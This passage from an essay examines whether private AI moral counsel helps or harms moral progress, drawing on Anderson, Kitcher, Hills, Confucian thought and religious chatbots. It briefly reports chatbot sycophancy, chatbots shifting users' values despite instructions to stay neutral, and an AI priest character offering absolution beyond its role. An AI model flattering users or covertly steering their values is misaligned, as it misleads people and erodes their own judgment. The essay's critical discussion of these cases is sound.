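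Elizabeth Anderson's evidence comes largely from the abolition of slavery. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she discusses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed both slavery and the subjection of women. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he proposed an emancipation so gradual that most people born into slavery at the time would have waited decades for their freedom. He recognized that slavery violated their rights but still gave great weight to the slaveholders' fortunes. Anderson sees this as a bias that careful reasoning had not removed.

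Slaveholders also claimed that the people they enslaved were happier than northern wage workers. Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not move south to be enslaved. The escapes were evidence about slavery as well as acts of resistance to it. She adds that criticism has to make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual, since otherwise they can avoid it. They can easily avoid a chatbot's criticism by closing the window.

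The people affected also improved on what their allies had planned for them. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, where freed people contested the terms of their work. She concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them.

If she is right, a private conversation leaves out the person most likely to find the mistake. Ruth may feel that she is the injured party, but Tom's number is blocked, so he can't tell her what she did to him. This matters more when the person asking has more power. An employer who asks a chatbot whether the wages he pays are fair can get a thoughtful answer without hearing from anyone who lives on them.

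Anderson's cases don't show that those who are harmed must always lead moral correction. Animals can't organize a protest, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to them because people saw or imagined their suffering and spoke for them. A chatbot could help the employer imagine his workers' hardship in the same way by asking him to work out a family's weekly budget on the wages he pays. Anderson also accepts that social movements can be wrong, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power.

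Her account of the gay rights movement supports a qualified defence of private counsel. She thinks coming out was critical because people revealed themselves to relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already knew and trusted them. She and Cushing recall that Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice deciding a gay rights case, told a trusted clerk that he knew no gay people. The clerk was gay but had never told Powell for fear of disapproval, though knowing might have changed Powell's mind.

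Strong sanctions can therefore stop people from correcting their own community. A chatbot might be the first listener someone like that clerk could safely talk to. But the people around him would learn nothing until he told one of them.

### Two kinds of moral problem

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher draws on the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love to try to explain how people could make moral progress more reliably. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), he distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which people complain and others ignore them, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have adopted their society's judgments and so do not complain.

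Private AI counsel would probably worsen exclusion, because Ruth can settle her view of the house without hearing Tom's complaint. But it might reduce false consciousness, because the woman whose friends all tell her to go home may learn that people elsewhere would not accept it. Her community can't easily correct that mistake, because she learned it from them.

Kitcher's remedy for exclusion is a conversation that represents the perspectives of everyone with a stake, in which proposals and judgments fit the best available information and participants engage with one another. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, this engagement includes opening one's heart to other people's needs and feelings. A chatbot can represent Tom's likely view and may have a good deal of general information about family disputes. But Tom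 isn't part of Ruth's conversation with the chatbot, so he can't answer her, and it can't make him feel that she has listened to him.

A talk with Ruth's friend does not meet these conditions either. Few conversations do, so Kitcher's standard is better for comparing advisers than for ruling one out. Kitcher thinks technology could help people have conversations that meet it. A chatbot that helped Ruth and Tom talk to each other would serve that purpose much better than one that advised them separately.

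Kitcher's critics doubt that conversation brought about the progress he describes. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, quotes a commentator who says much of this history is about power and how the dominated eventually seized it. Nobody had invited the suffragists, for example, to converse. Kellogg himself thinks that neither conversation nor force alone explains how firm preferences change, and that open conflict can shift habits and the terms of a debate. This objection makes private advice look worse, because if people change partly when others refuse to go along with them, they will learn less from an adviser that never refuses them anything they need.

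Kitcher proposes that societies address false consciousness by periodically reviewing their assumptions about particular groups, even when nobody has complained. Chatbots might help start such reviews by telling millions of users about other ways of life. But chatbots could also spread one account of what counts as oppression to every community, including those whose members reject it for good reasons.

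### What people learn from friction

Disagreement with other people may also teach skills that private advice does not. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made a case for it in the *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), published alongside Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says such friction "doesn't make us feel good" but that people learn from it. The more distorted the feedback they get, she argues, the less they know how to navigate the real social world.

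The philosopher Shannon Vallor had described a similar danger in 2015, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. She compared it to craft workers no longer practising their skills after machines took over their tasks. People need practice to become good at moral judgment too. To hear Tom out while he is angry, Ruth has to notice what hurts him and keep her temper, and she can't learn this only by reading about it. Vallor thought technology could also build moral skills, so a chatbot that rehearsed the phone call with Ruth might do some good.

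Both arguments are plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured how people responded to one conflict, not whether they became worse at handling conflicts over the years. People also learn different things from different kinds of friction. If Tom tells Ruth that he was ashamed of being out of work, she learns something about him, whereas a convert whose congregation shuns him mostly learns to keep quiet.

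People may learn most from friction when it comes from many different people. In *The Flip Side of Interacting for too Long With a Chatbot?*, Raicu recommends dance classes in which people change partners every few minutes and have to adjust to each one's size, skill and mistakes. A person surrounded by one close-knit group gets plenty of correction but little of that variety.

### What a better AI adviser could do

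Some philosophers have proposed AI advisers meant to improve people's moral judgment. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe one in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They based it on the ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts and has no bias. The adviser would approximate this judge in gathering facts and reasoning consistently, but it would apply the user's own moral principles. If Ruth believed in forgiveness but wouldn't forgive Tom, the adviser could ask her what justified the exception.

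Such an adviser could catch mistakes that an indulgent friend would overlook, without imposing one outlook on everybody. But it starts from the user's principles, so a slaveholder whose principles consistently allowed slavery would get advice that allowed it too. Anderson's complaint about abstract reasoning also applies, because people can apply a principle such as equality while leaving out those it ought to protect.

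In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a system that would leave more of the thinking to users. It would help them reach their own conclusions by asking questions, clarifying concepts, supplying facts and testing arguments. It might ask Ruth whether she would judge Tom as harshly if he had been ill instead of out of work.

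Even an assistant that avoids verdicts may influence people, though. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots temporarily shifted people's values despite their instructions to stay neutral.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills explains why it might matter whether people think through moral questions themselves. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of working them out, Eleanor accepts a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain in her own words why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case.

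Hills thinks understanding matters because it helps people do the right thing for the right reasons. If a chatbot tells Ruth to write to Tom and she obeys, she may repair the relationship, but she may need to ask again when she falls out with a cousin. In the experiments, people followed advice just as readily when it came without good reasons, which suggests that this kind of deference is common.

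People defer to priests and parents on moral questions, as well as to AI. Deferring may be the better choice for someone whose own judgment is badly biased, as Condorcet's seems to have been about slavery. Hills wants people to weigh advice and form their own view, which they can do with a chatbot as well as with a friend.

### Time alone

Not every tradition treats conversation as the main route to moral improvement. *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship* (Wang, 2026) describes a kind of solitude that Confucian thinkers prize. Two classic texts, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*, teach that an exemplary person is watchful over himself when alone. Only he can observe his own motives, and with nobody to impress he can find out whether he is sincere. Two friends who have each examined themselves this way can then help each other become more humane.

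Companion chatbots promise that users need never be alone. Wang concludes that this promise is morally corrosive because it removes the solitude that real friendship depends on. For Ruth, that solitude would mean spending some time alone with her doubts about Tom before she asked anyone. A chatbot that answers at midnight may end those doubts before she has examined them.

The Confucian argument can also be a reason to criticize communities that leave their members no time alone. It conflicts with Haidt's view that people rarely overturn their first intuition by reflecting alone, though Haidt was describing what people usually do and the Confucian texts describe a demanding discipline.

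Sincere reflection can still miss a great deal. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts Anderson's example of John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious while captain of a slave ship, and had no scruples about the trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge it. Reflecting alone may help Ruth admit what she already half knows about her motives, but she can't learn from it why Tom stayed away.

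### Chatbots built by religious communities

A community could try to keep its moral outlook by building its own chatbot. ABC News describes GitaGPT, a free service on which AI avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. The guru Sadhguru has added to his app an AI feature that answers from a database of his teachings, and the self-help author Deepak Chopra offers a "Digital Deepak" that draws on decades of his talks and writings.

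Catholics have similar tools. Magisterium AI answers questions from a library of Church documents and cites them. In 2024 the American organization Catholic Answers introduced Father Justin, an animated AI priest. Users reported that the character had offered absolution, which only a real priest can give. Within days the organization made the character a layman.

These systems, like separate defaults for the village and the city, could preserve differences between communities even if people stopped asking one another for advice. They might also disagree with users more firmly than ordinary chatbots do, since the best models in *FaithfulBench* were much less likely to back down when given a detailed guide to a religious tradition.

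But the same text can support different advice, so someone has to choose between readings. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that "A sacred text needs a community" to interpret it. On GitaGPT, a web developer and a language model now do part of the interpreting. Sahu trusts the result because he regards the Gita as the word of God, and asks how Krishna could mislead anyone. A user who agreed might find the chatbot harder to question than a human guru, because people can see a guru make mistakes.

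A community's own chatbot could also strengthen official teaching against members who disagree with it. Arguments among believers have changed what many traditions teach, but a chatbot limited to approved texts would tend to give the approved side. Two Catholics who argue in a parish hall may each learn why the other disagrees. If they each ask the same Catholic chatbot at home instead, they may learn the doctrine but not each other's objections to it.

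Some believers have good reason to prefer a machine to their clergy. Bucar links distrust of religious authorities partly to sexual abuse scandals. When clergy committed abuse, their community's power to rebuke ordinary members did not protect those members from its leaders. In a Catholic magazine's reader survey published with Cruz's *Should you heed AI’s spiritual advice?* (2026), however, only 16% said they would be comfortable telling a chatbot something they would not tell a priest, pastor or mentor, while 72% said they would not. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent Catholics in general.

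A parish chatbot could use the words of Ruth's own Church to tell her to forgive her brother, but it would not see her on Sunday or notice that she still hadn't written to him. The parish could change that by having the chatbot alert the priest. Ruth might then get the call she needs, but the woman with the violent husband would lose the one adviser she could consult without her community finding out.
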